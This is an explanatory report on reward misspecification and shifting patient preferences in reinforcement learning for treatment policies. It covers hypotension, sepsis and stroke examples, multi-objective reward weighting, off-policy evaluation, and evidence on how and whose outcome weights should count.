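# Reward misspecification and changing patient preferences in reinforcement learning for treatment decisions

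## What does a treatment policy optimise?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions. Each step receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the program searches for the rule that maximises the total reward. In medicine the decisions are treatments, and the rule, called a policy, specifies which treatment to give in each state a patient may be in. Statisticians call a policy that adapts treatment to a patient's history a dynamic treatment regime. In *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) surveyed uses from chronic disease to critical care. They argued that these methods suit medicine because treatment is a long sequence of decisions whose effects may show only much later.

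Whoever writes the reward decides how much survival counts against breathlessness, a damaged kidney or the price of a drug. The policy keeps maximising that reward even if it does not match what patients and clinicians want. Reward misspecification means that the reward failed to express what they wanted when they settled on it. Preference shift means that the reward was right at the time, but the people concerned now weigh the same outcomes differently.

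One example is a patient in intensive care with acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure, which *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg. The two first-line treatments are a fluid bolus and a vasopressor. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) defines a fluid bolus as at least 250 millilitres given into a vein within an hour. A vasopressor is a drug that raises blood pressure and is given as a continuous infusion. Both treatments should raise the pressure quickly and push more blood through the organs. However, too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage the organs later, as Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*.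 Every hour, the clinician can give fluids, a vasopressor, both or neither.

### The decision process

*Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses these four options and the records of 15,653 intensive-care stays. Its set-up has the standard parts of a Markov decision process.

The *state* s is a summary of the patient at a given hour. Zhang and colleagues started from 111 features, including vital signs and past treatments. The *action* a is one of the four options. The *transition* function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after treatment a in state s, so it represents the disease and the body's response. The *reward* R(s, a) is the score for taking action a in state s. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Zhang and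 colleagues set it at 0.98, so if each step lasts an hour, a benefit 24 hours away counts for about 62% of the same benefit now. Choosing γ therefore also involves a judgement about how much later benefits matter.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains everything in the patient's past that bears on the future. The learned policy can depend heavily on how the state summarises that past. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, into 100 clusters and learned a policy on them. When they repeated this from four other random starting points, using the same data and algorithm, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

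A policy π gives each action a probability in each state. Its *value* V^π(s) is the total discounted reward to expect from state s onward under π. The *Q-function* Q^π(s, a) is the total to expect after giving treatment a now and following π from the next hour on. For the best possible policy, Q obeys a recursive equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over next states s′, and the maximum is over the treatments a′ available in s′. A treatment's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment that can follow. Q also determines the policy, since the best treatment in a state is the one with the highest Q.

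### Several outcomes, one number

We have not yet specified what R should contain. Zhang and colleagues tried three versions. The first scored blood pressure and urine output each hour, the second used the estimated chance of death after each treatment, and the third gave 1 for leaving intensive care alive and 0 for dying. The three policies differed slightly from one another and stayed close to what clinicians had done, which is mildly reassuring about the choice among those three rewards. But none of the rewards penalises the side effects of treatment, and the method only allowed treatments that enough similar patients had received, which limits how far any reward could move the policy from past practice. In *POPCORN* (2020), another study of hypotension, the trade-offs in the hourly reward came from a conversation with one critical care physician, who helped to draw it up.

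A more open way to write the reward is to keep the outcomes apart. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, set out the standard form, in which each step returns a list of K numbers R1, ..., RK, one per outcome. A list of outcome weights w, all positive and summing to one, then turns them into a single reward:

R_w = w1·R1 + ... + wK·RK

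This step is called scalarisation. Because totals and averages are linear, the value of a policy under w is the sum of its values on the separate outcomes, weighted by w.

Suppose three policies for the hypotensive patient score as follows on two outcomes, blood flow to the organs and freedom from fluid overload. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Blood flow | Freedom from overload | Total at w = (0.7, 0.3) | Total at w = (0.3, 0.7) |
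|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids early | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Vasopressor early | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| A little of both | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

When most of the weight is on blood flow, the early fluids policy scores highest. When the weights are reversed, the early vasopressor policy scores highest, and a hospital that kept the fluids policy would lose 3.1 points per patient. This loss is the old policy's regret under the new weights. Patients respond to treatment in the same way in both columns.

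All three policies are *Pareto-optimal* among the three, meaning that none of them can be swapped for another that is better on one outcome without being worse on the other. The set of such policies is the Pareto front. But "a little of both" never has the highest total, whatever the weights, so a weighted sum can miss a compromise that some patients would choose. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that every point on the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of weights, but the result depends on allowing policies that randomise. A coin toss between the first two policies scores 7 and 5.5 on average, which beats the compromise on both outcomes. However, Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to having their medicine picked at random.

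Doubling the weight on an outcome does not necessarily double how much of it the policy delivers, so an engineer who adjusts weights by hand has to guess the effect. Some preferences also cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. For example, a patient may not mind swelling up to a point but refuse to accept more, whatever the benefit, and no fixed weight on swelling can describe that.

### Learning from records

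*Fitted Q-iteration*, a common way to learn a policy from records, estimates the Q-function by repeated regression:

1. Cut the records into single steps, each with a state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state.
2. Start with a Q-function that is zero everywhere.
3. For each step, compute a target: the reward received, plus γ times the highest current Q among the treatments available in the next state.
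4. Fit a regression, often a neural network, that predicts the target from the state and the treatment. This is the new Q-function.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps. Each round looks one step further into the future.

Fitted Q-iteration is *model-free*, because it never separately estimates how patients respond to treatment. *Model-based* learning first estimates the transition function, then uses that estimate as a simulator to work out a good policy. If the reward weights change, fitted Q-iteration needs a new fit, because the reward enters every target in every round and the finished Q-function depends on the weights used. A transition model does not depend on the reward weights, so in principle one can keep it and swap the reward.

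Using a model to estimate a policy's value also introduces errors. Gottesman and colleagues built a model from sepsis records, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. Given the usual length of stay and the discounting, a policy would have a value of about 50 if every patient survived. But the estimated value of the model's best policy was around 70.

Most successes of reinforcement learning, in games for instance, came from programs that could try actions freely and learn from the results. Researchers cannot try doubtful treatments on critically ill patients outside a formal trial, so they use *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns only from past records. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies of this kind from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five tested their policies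 only against historical data, two tested them in a simulated environment, and three ran a prospective trial in people.

Records contain only the treatments clinicians chose. In the sepsis data, almost every very sick patient received aggressive treatment, and many of them died. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. The data had hardly any untreated cases that could lower the estimated value of minimal treatment, and the maximum in the third step above selects whichever treatment has the highest estimate, even if the estimate is high only because nobody tried that treatment.

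### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Before anyone uses a new policy, *off-policy evaluation* can estimate its performance from data produced by other treatment decisions. Two estimators are common in the clinical literature.

*Weighted importance sampling* reuses the outcomes of past patients and counts most heavily those whose care resembled what the new policy would have done. For each patient, it multiplies together, over all time steps, the ratio

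π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π is the new policy and π_b is the clinicians' past behaviour, which analysts usually have to estimate as well. The product is the patient's importance weight (nothing to do with the outcome weights w). The value estimate is the average total reward of the patients, each counted according to this weight. Say the new policy always gives fluids, and clinicians gave them a quarter of the time. A patient who received fluids three hours running then has a weight of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A patient who missed them even once has a weight of zero.

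When stays are long, very few patients have any weight in the estimate. Of 3,855 test patients in the sepsis study, Gottesman and colleagues found that on average only 25 had any weight under the learned policy, and those patients had unusually short stays. Even a policy that always picked the clinicians' most common choice kept only 167. The remaining patients can also be unrepresentative. One version of the estimator ranked "never treat anyone" above every other policy because the patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors were the least ill.

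Policies that stay close to existing practice are easier to evaluate on past data. Zhang and colleagues reported effective sample sizes of around 1,900, from 3,914 test stays, for their three hypotension policies. The policies' estimated values were −0.93, −0.94 and −0.94, against −1.11 for the clinicians. But a policy that departs so little from what clinicians already do has less room to improve on it.

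*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the filter. It runs the same regression loop as fitted Q-iteration, except that the target in the third step uses the treatment that the policy under test would give next, instead of the one with the highest estimated value. The estimate is the average of the resulting values over patients' starting states. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling on a sepsis simulator, where the true value of a policy is known. They trained 96 policies and compared each estimator's ranking with the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Fitted Q-evaluation scored 0.89 and weighted importance sampling scored 0.74. The values that the learning algorithm had assigned to its own policies scored below 0.3, which is a good reason to distrust any study that reports only those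 values.

The simulator made the estimators look somewhat better than they would on hospital records, because its 10,000 training episodes assigned treatments at random and so included many examples of every option. Fitted Q-evaluation still needs a regression that can represent the true Q-function, and any distortion in the data carries over into its estimates. When Frost and colleagues averaged records from 30 virtual diabetes patients into blocks of two or four hours, as many clinical studies do, the estimator predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times what the policies achieved.

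Both methods also take the reward as given. If the reward is misspecified, a high estimate means only that the policy will do well on the wrong objective. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) ruled out importance sampling on a Korean stroke registry because the effective sample was 0.21%. It found that fitted Q-evaluation on the same registry could still credit a policy with gains that came from a flawed reward. Analysts can estimate each outcome separately. A fixed policy's value under any weights is then a weighted sum of these estimates, but this does not determine which weights are right.

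### Wrong reward, new weights or different patients

Suppose clinicians on a ward start to override the system whenever it recommends fluids. There are several possible explanations.

The reward may have been wrong from the start. For example, it may have been based on blood pressure when the goal was survival with working organs. Gottesman and colleagues warn that maintaining a blood pressure target may not correlate strongly with lower mortality. In other cases, the reward includes the right outcomes but weights them incorrectly. If it omits an outcome, such as fluid overload, adjusting the weights on the others cannot correct it.

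Alternatively, the reward was sound but the weights have since changed, because the patient's priorities changed or because the system now serves another ward. Hayes and colleagues distinguish this case from a change in the dynamics, since the decision process stays the same and only the preferences outside it are new. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023), whose experiments include real hypotension data, distinguishes the reward in the learning phase from the reward at deployment. The corresponding terms in this report are learning-phase weights and deployment weights.

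The third possibility is that the patients or the disease have changed. If the ward now admits people with weaker hearts, a litre of fluid does more harm than it did in the training records. The transition function is then out of date, and so is any policy learned from it, however well the reward matches what people want. This is a large subject, so this report covers it only where it is easy to confuse with the other two possibilities.

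Comparing predictions with what happens to patients helps to distinguish a change in the patients from a fault in the reward. If blood pressure and fluid balance after treatment no longer match what the old records would predict, the patients have probably changed, and the remedy is new data. If the predictions hold and clinicians still object, the reward is suspect. Treatment records cannot show whether the reward was always wrong or has become wrong, because they contain what clinicians did and what followed, but not what anyone wanted. Answering that question requires a record of what patients and clinicians asked for when they chose the weights.

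## Why do the weights over patient outcomes change?

Asking patients how important each outcome is rarely yields usable weights, because most say that nearly everything matters. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At each interview, between 68% and 89% of participants rated comfort, independence, quality of life, support for those close to them and staying out of hospital as important. A clinician couldn't tell from those ratings what to do when a treatment improves comfort but requires a hospital stay.

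Researchers often use a discrete choice experiment instead. Respondents repeatedly choose between two imaginary treatments with different benefits and side effects, and a regression estimates how strongly each feature affected the choices. Doane, Boeri and colleagues (2024), in *Preferences for attributes of oral antipsychotic treatments*, gave 12 such choices to each of 144 people with schizophrenia and 152 with bipolar I disorder. In the schizophrenia group, symptom relief made up 31.4% of the total difference in value between the best and the worst treatment. Sexual dysfunction made up 23.4%, weight gain 21.3%, sedation 15.9% and akathisia, a distressing restlessness, 8.0%.

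Those shares depend on the range of each outcome that the survey offered, so they can't be read directly as outcome weights. The largest weight gain in this survey was 11 pounds, and weight gain would presumably have had a larger share if the maximum had been 30. Exchange rates between outcomes depend less on the range. If an improvement in symptoms adds 1.5 units and a gain of four pounds subtracts 0.5, each pound subtracts 0.125, so a patient should accept up to 12 pounds for the improvement. Based on the survey's estimates, respondents with schizophrenia would accept a gain of 9.8 pounds to move from "a little" to "some" improvement. The choices were hypothetical, and the research team included staff of the drug company Alkermes.

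### Patients differ from one another

An average weighting of outcomes can hide large differences between patients. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2010), in *Inverse Preference Elicitation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, point out that a policy for minimising psychotic symptoms tends to choose aggressive drugs, while a policy for minimising side effects chooses milder and less effective ones. Neither goal is right for every patient. Wezenberg, Bouws and colleagues (2026), in *Antipsychotic Medication Preferences*, analysed answers from 8,743 people with experience of psychosis who had used a Dutch online decision aid. Of those who answered the question about weight gain, 68.0% found it unacceptable, and the rest were neutral or would tolerate it. Women objected to weight gain more than men did, men objected more to sexual dysfunction, and people over 65 were the most tolerant of both.

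Evidence from prostate cancer suggests that a system could not reliably read the weights off a patient's record. Menges, Piatti and colleagues (2023), in *Patient and General Population Preferences Regarding the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, surveyed 77 Swiss patients with metastatic disease and 311 other men. In their analysis, 76% of the men fell into a group that mainly wanted to avoid side effects, and the rest into a group that mainly wanted to live longer. Age, current health, stage of disease and earlier side effects did not clearly predict which group a man belonged to. Among the patients, an extra year of life had an average weight of 1.20, and the standard deviation between individuals was larger, at 1.31. A policy trained on the average would suit few of these men, so the hospital would have to ask each one about his preferences.

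### Living with a side effect

Patients who have lived with a treatment may come to weigh symptoms and side effects differently, according to Lizotte and Laber (2016) in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*. They therefore call it unreasonable to keep the weights fixed from the start for some clinical decisions, although this is the simplest way to build a treatment policy. Their claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed.

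In *Patient preferences of chemotherapy treatment options and tolerance of chemotherapy side effects*, 167 people with advanced lung cancer said at least twice how long they would tolerate side effects. Of those who first answered in years, 36% later answered in months, while 24% of those who first answered in months later answered in years. Nearly half the patients changed category, but the changes largely cancelled out, and the test for a net direction was not significant (p = 0.48). A rule that added weight to side effects after every round of chemotherapy would have been wrong for many of these patients.

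*Relevant Study*, a survey about advanced pancreatic cancer, found a clearer direction of change. It asked patients for the shortest extension of life that would matter to them, and then whether they would accept heavy side effects in exchange for an extension twice that long. The share who would accept fell from 70% to 43% between the first two interviews. This was the only significant change among the questions about side effects (p = 0.04), so it could be due to chance.

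Other studies compare people who have had a side effect with people who have not. According to *Patient Preferences Regarding Chemotherapy in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, hair loss mattered more to women who had never experienced it than to women who had, while the other side effects mattered about equally to both groups. *Patient Preferences for Attributes of Chemotherapy for Lung Cancer*, a Japanese choice experiment, instead reports that experience with drugs and their side effects substantially affected preferences.

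Such comparisons cannot show that experience was the cause, and *Patients' preferences for adjuvant chemotherapy in early-stage breast cancer* shows why. Before treatment began, patients who went on to have chemotherapy would accept it for a median benefit of 1%, while those who did not have it wanted 12%. A survey after treatment would have found much the same gap and might have attributed it to experience. Neither group changed significantly over three interviews, and the correlations between one interview and the next ranged from 0.57 to 0.66. That is decent evidence of stability, although with correlations of that size, some individuals' preferences may still have changed.

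### From cure to comfort

The weights might change most when a cure is no longer possible and care turns to comfort. In *A Longitudinal Evaluation of the Preferences of Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Yong, Lim and colleagues ran the same choice experiment twice in Malaysia, three months apart. At the start, relief from severe physical disability was worth about three times as much to patients as an extra year of life. Three months later, the relative importance of physical function, pain control and cost had risen significantly. However, valid responses fell from 100 to 45, and patients well enough to answer again may differ from the rest.

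*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, reviewing 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or treatment preferences. Earlier reviews had concluded that such preferences were stable. Murali and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that patients in the older studies were asked only twice, a short time apart. Among the 15 better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher with each additional interview.

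But the review counts a patient as unstable after a single change at any time, so more interviews would produce more apparent change even if nobody's preferences moved. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 10% chance of being wrong. Two interviews would then show a "change" in 18% of patients, and seven interviews in 52%. Real drift should also increase with time, yet the length of follow-up made no detectable difference, although 15 studies are too few to settle this.

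Noise probably doesn't explain all of the changes, because several of the studies linked them to hospital admission, distress or a poor understanding of the prognosis. These changes went in different directions. Patients who felt hopeless tended to move towards quality of life, while those who misunderstood their prognosis tended to move towards aggressive care. In one study, poorer well-being made patients more likely to prefer dying in an institution, and in another, a recent hospital stay made them more likely to prefer dying at home. A reward that automatically shifts weight from survival to comfort as the disease advances would therefore misrepresent many patients.

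Several findings also suggest that preferences are stable. Murali and colleagues cite a study that interviewed patients twice over six years and found that fewer than a quarter changed their goals. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports that at least 80% of participants gave a stable rating to each of five preferences, but the wish to extend life, which a treatment policy most needs to get right, was stable in 61%.

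Comparisons of patients at different stages of disease show little difference in their priorities. *Patient preferences for pancreatic cancer treatment (PERSEUS)* (Lansbergen, Smith and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 165 Dutch patients with early-stage disease and 62 with late-stage disease, and life expectancy mattered most to both groups by a wide margin. But most respondents had already had treatment and lived long enough to fill in a survey. Patients who had declined treatment and received only supportive care were hard to reach, and they are the most likely to have put comfort first.

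### When the patient's yardstick moves

A patient with chronic fatigue may report a score of 4 out of 10 one year and 3 the next without being any less tired, because she has grown used to it. Psychologists call this response shift, a change over time in the meaning of a person's answers about their own quality of life. It takes three forms. In *recalibration*, the patient's internal standard changes, as in this example. In *reprioritisation*, some parts of life start to matter more and others less. In *reconceptualisation*, the patient comes to mean something different by quality of life.

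These forms affect different parts of the reward. Reprioritisation changes the outcome weights w. Recalibration distorts the measured outcome but leaves the weights unchanged. For example, if the reward uses self-reported fatigue and a patient gets used to being tired, a learning algorithm will attribute the reported improvement to the current drug. Changing the weights would not correct that error. Reconceptualisation may require adding a new outcome to the reward.

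To detect recalibration, researchers often use a "then-test", in which patients rescore their earlier condition by their present standard. One questionnaire for detecting reprioritisation has patients name the five areas of life that matter most and divide 100 points among them, which comes close to asking for w directly. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies using these and other methods. Response shift was detected in 130 of them, but only 16.3% of the 4,868 effects tested across all 150 studies were positive. The studies averaged about 32 tests each. With 32 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, a study would have about an 80% chance of at least one false positive even if no shift had occurred. The 16.3% is still well above 5%, so some of the shifts are probably real.

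These shifts are also typically small. Most median effects for recalibration lay between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and those for reprioritisation and reconceptualisation rarely exceeded 0.15. Sawatzky and colleagues found wide variation around these medians, so a particular patient's shift could still be large.

Even the detected shifts can be due to random measurement error. *Item response theory and factor analysis* reports recalibration at six months in 11 of 22 quality-of-life scales among 381 women with breast cancer. Patients with high initial scores tended to lower their rating of their past condition, and patients with low initial scores tended to raise it. Random error in the first answers would produce the same pattern.

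### Clinicians, hospitals and budgets

The weights in a system can change because the patient's own priorities change or because someone else sets the weights. In *Relevant Study*, 47% of patients but only 9% of clinicians would accept heavy side effects for the shortest extension of life they thought worthwhile.

Doctors sometimes give less weight to longer life than patients do and sometimes more, so a designer cannot correct for the difference by always adjusting in the same direction. The review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* includes surveys that found each pattern. In one, 42% of patients and 18% of physicians thought six months of chemotherapy worthwhile for one extra month of life. In another, 80% of physicians and half of patients chose 24 months on an immunotherapy with frequent severe side effects over three months free of pain without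 tumour treatment.

Clinicians also disagree with one another. *Preferences of healthcare providers regarding future follow-up care* sorted providers into three groups by how they would organise care after cancer. One group, 28% of the providers, strongly disliked extensive follow-up tasks almost regardless of the patient, and 35 of its 40 members were general practitioners. Weights taken from hospital specialists could therefore differ considerably from the priorities in general practice. The mix of patients may also change when a system is used in another country. In *Patient preferences do matter*, a breast cancer survey in six European countries, respondents from France made up 43% of one preference group and 22% of another.

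The weight on cost could fall sharply if an insurer began to cover a patient's drug, even if the patient's values stayed the same. The 101 patients in *Patient Preferences for Post‐Radical Cystectomy Treatment in Muscle‐Invasive Bladder Cancer*, a Japanese study, would give up 1.87 years free of disease to keep their annual costs at 10,000 yen instead of 650,000. They would give up about as much, 1.92 years, to keep the risk of serious side effects at 8% instead of 72%.

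A shortage of beds works differently, because the cost falls on someone else. One way to represent it is to subtract a price for each day a patient occupies a bed:

reward = value of the patient's own outcomes − λ × days in the bed

Here λ is the health another patient loses by waiting a day. Suppose two extra days in hospital would improve a patient's recovery by 3 units. On a quiet ward, λ is close to zero and she should stay. She should also stay at λ = 1, since 3 − 2 is positive, but go home at λ = 2, since 3 − 4 is negative. Her outcome weights are the same in all three cases.

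### What a changed answer means

A man with prostate cancer might accept a drug in March and refuse it in September. The refusal alone does not show why his answer changed.

His health may have changed while his weights stayed constant. The patients surveyed by Menges and colleagues would on average give up six months of life to avoid moderate fatigue. With that trade-off, he should accept a tiring drug when it is expected to add ten months of life, and refuse it when his disease has advanced and it is expected to add two. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* describes the same pattern in three studies. Fewer people chose life-sustaining treatment as death or serious decline became more likely, and more chose it when it offered a longer extension of life. A good policy already responds to this change in the patient's state. If someone also reduced the weight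 on survival, the system would count the same decline twice.

The patient may instead have learned more about his prognosis. Perhaps in March he believed that the drug could cure him. In that case, the model of the disease was right from the start and his expectations were wrong, so the remedy is to explain the prognosis and ask about his preferences again before changing the weights.

The March answer may instead have been unreliable. Choice experiments are demanding, and nearly half of the early-stage patients surveyed by Lansbergen and colleagues found theirs at least a little difficult to complete. In *Balancing benefits and risks in lung cancer therapies*, 57% of Belgian and 66.5% of Italian respondents always chose the option with the highest survival. Some may have been taking a shortcut rather than expressing a real preference. Either way, their answers show only that survival outweighed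 the side effects in the options presented, and they set no upper limit on its weight. A system that refits itself to every noisy answer would switch treatments back and forth for no reason. It is more sensible to repeat the question in other words and to favour treatments that do well across the plausible range of weights.

If none of these explanations fits, his preferences have probably changed. The weights should then change too, and the system needs the policy that is best for the new weights, even if they change mid-treatment. Dismissing a real change as noise would leave him on a treatment he no longer wants.

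### Whose weights should count?

An 80-year-old woman is recovering from pneumonia. On the fifth day she could go home, but she lives alone and would like three more days. Her daughter, who would have to look after her, wants a week. The doctor worries about infections caught in hospital and would discharge her tomorrow, and four people in the emergency department are waiting for a bed. If the reward contains a term for length of stay, the patient and her daughter would give it a positive weight, while the doctor and the hospital would give it a negative one.

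Surveys give limited help. Staying out of hospital was important to about 80% of the frail older people described earlier, but the number of hospital visits had no significant average effect on the Dutch pancreatic cancer patients' choices. The first group rated one item at a time, while the second had to trade visits against months of life. Neither survey covered length of stay specifically. *Population Preferences for Treatment in Life-Limiting Illness*, an Australian study, found no earlier choice experiment on how people value time in hospital or at home with different levels of functioning.

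The argument for using the patient's weights is that she lives with the result and other people are poor at guessing what she wants. It is strongest for outcomes that affect only her, and weaker for the use of a hospital bed, because people in the emergency department bear part of the burden of her choice. If she wrote down her wishes years ago, it is also unclear whether to use those or her current ones. Murali and colleagues conclude that care planning should prepare patients and families to decide at the time instead of relying on earlier documents, but this works only while the patient is able to decide.

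When a patient cannot say what she values, her family may know best, but relatives also have their own interests. *Preferences for Palliative and End of Life Care*, a review of choice experiments, found that patients and their proxies both put pain control ahead of longer survival. Beyond that, patients emphasised access to care, timely information and a low risk of side effects, while proxies emphasised cost, quality and delivery. So it matters whether a daughter is asked what her mother would want or what she herself wants. The burden on the daughter is real, but it belongs in the reward as a separate outcome.

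Unlike the patient, clinicians have seen many people go home too early, which is a good reason to trust their estimate of her risk of readmission. But this experience does not give them authority over how much she should mind that risk, and the disagreements among clinicians suggest that training does not settle that question.

The hospital can argue that its weights are fairer because patients who are still waiting have no say in another patient's treatment. A public insurer can add that taxpayers should decide what their money buys. But healthy people may weigh illness differently from the sick. In the Swiss survey, men from the general population gave an extra year of life about half the weight that patients did. They would also have given up 43 months of life to avoid severe heart disease, while patients would have given up 23.

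Averaging all these views into one list of weights would be a mistake, because nobody could later tell whether the system sent the woman home for her own good or to free the bed. It seems better to let her set the weights on her own outcomes, take the predictions from clinicians and data, and have the hospital publish a single penalty per bed-day that applies to every patient. The main objection is that this penalty must rise when the ward is full, so two identical patients could be kept for different lengths of time in different weeks. But staff on crowded wards already make such choices, and a published penalty would at least let patients see and contest them.

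## When is the reward wrong from the start, and can it be learned instead?

Even if a ward agreed on what each outcome is worth, someone would still have to express it as a number that a program can compute from hospital records. Designers of clinical rewards mostly work with the deaths, laboratory values, vital signs and doses in those records, which rarely include comfort, independence or the patient's own judgment of the result.

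### Three rewards for the same treatment

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compares three hand-written rewards from earlier sepsis research. All three are for the same task, choosing doses of fluids and vasopressor every four hours.

The simplest reward uses only the final outcome. The algorithm receives 0 at every step until the last, then +R if the patient survives or −R if the patient dies. Survival matters to nearly everyone, so this goal is hard to fault. But a patient may need 18 decisions over three days, and the algorithm has to work out which of them helped from a single number. It also receives the same +R for a survivor who walks home as for one who leaves dependent on dialysis.

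The other two rewards keep the final outcome and add *proxies*, which are frequent measurements that stand in for what matters. One of them uses lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems. Each step earns

c0 · tanh(number of failing organs) + c1 · (change in SOFA) + c2 · tanh(change in lactate)

where the designer sets the coefficients c0, c1 and c2 by hand, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The third reward subtracts NEWS2, a warning score that hospitals compute from vital signs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

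The coefficients in a reward determine how outcomes are traded off against each other. Suppose the reward is +10 for survival, −10 for death, and −0.5 for each extra SOFA point. Two extra points then lower the reward by 1, which is also how much a five-percentage-point higher risk of death lowers the expected reward. A designer who picks 0.5 because training runs smoothly has made that tradeoff for the patient, perhaps without noticing.

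Details that look purely technical can matter as much. The tanh of 2 is 0.96 and the tanh of 6 is almost exactly 1, so the first term above hardly distinguishes two failing organs from six. The NEWS2 reward penalizes patients for as long as they are ill. A patient who recovers slowly over 18 steps at a score of 0.5 loses 9 points, while one who dies after four steps at 0.8 loses 3.2. The early death gets the higher total unless the final reward for survival exceeds that for death by more than 5.8.

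Tan and colleagues computed all three rewards for the same patients and correlated each patient's total with what happened to them:

| Reward | Days free of organ support | Death in hospital | Vasopressor dose | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death only | 0.38 | −0.64 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.48 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

Adding organ scores and lactate to the reward made feedback more frequent but weakened the reward's correlation with days free of organ support, a measure of recovery. NEWS2 weakened the correlation further.

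The choice of reward can also decide whether reinforcement learning appears to work. In *Position* (2024), Luo, Pan and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Performance varied considerably with the evaluation metric and with how they set up the decision process. Under some combinations of reward and evaluation method, a policy that picked treatments at random beat the trained policies. In those cases, the score alone doesn't show whether the training failed or the measure of performance is flawed.

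### A gain that depended on the reward

The most detailed account of how a clinical reward can mislead comes from stroke care. After a stroke caused by a clot, doctors prescribe drugs that make further clots less likely. Rhee asked whether reinforcement learning could improve on doctors' choices for 44,894 patients in a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. All the patients were admitted after new national guidelines in 2018. Each patient had two decision points, the acute phase and discharge. The six options combined antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins or left them out.

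The main outcome was the modified Rankin score three months later, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The standard version of the final reward was

−(Rankin score) / 6, minus 0.3 if the patient died, plus 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

A smaller reward came earlier, for the change in stroke severity over the first day, although about 80% of records lacked that measurement.

Rhee first tested five families of algorithms with the same reward, and none showed a gain over the doctors. The study covers 14 reward designs, but the important comparisons between them used only conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of treatments that are rare in the records.

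With the standard reward, the learned policy's estimated value exceeded the doctors' by 0.0069 (p = 0.048). One Rankin point is worth 0.167 on this scale, so the gain was about a twenty-fifth of a point. When Rhee added a penalty of 0.2 for early deterioration (a worsening of at least four points on a stroke severity scale within 72 hours), the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). Rhee also checked for confounding with the E-value, a common estimate of how strongly a hidden factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to account for the whole gain. The E-value was 18.37, which looks very safe, although Rhee had to improvise the conversion from policy values.

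Rhee argues that the policy's small but seemingly solid improvement came from what the study calls *reward-embedded confounding*, in which the reward reflects how ill patients were before treatment. A Rankin score after three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was on arrival, and doctors treat severe strokes differently. For example, among patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), those who received anticoagulants had an average severity of 6.8, against 4.2 for those who did not. If the evaluation adjusts for severity imperfectly, a policy that favours the drugs given to milder cases is credited with those patients' better recoveries. Severe strokes are also more likely to worsen early, so the added penalty would strengthen the effect.

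To test this, Rhee took the expected course of the illness out of the reward:

1. Train a model to predict each patient's three-month score from their condition at the start, leaving out the treatments. The model explained 70% of the variation.
2. Replace the final reward with −(actual score − predicted score) / 6.
3. Train a new policy on this reward and estimate its gain over the doctors again.

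A patient whose predicted score was 4 and who ended at 3 now earns +0.17, where the raw score would have given −0.5. A patient with a predicted score of 1 who ended at 1 earns nothing. Rhee applied the same correction to the early-deterioration penalty, which gives five estimates of the gain:

| Penalty for early deterioration | Raw Rankin score | Expected score subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
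| As recorded | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Expected risk subtracted | not reported | +0.0025 |

Neither +0.0033 (p = 0.13) nor +0.0025 (p = 0.29) differs clearly from zero. The gain in one-year scores from 35,744 patients also fell, from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Two checks without reinforcement learning also fit Rhee's explanation. The apparent benefit of statins shrank by 75% under the same correction, and a direct analysis found no significant reduction in further clot-related strokes in any of three drug comparisons.

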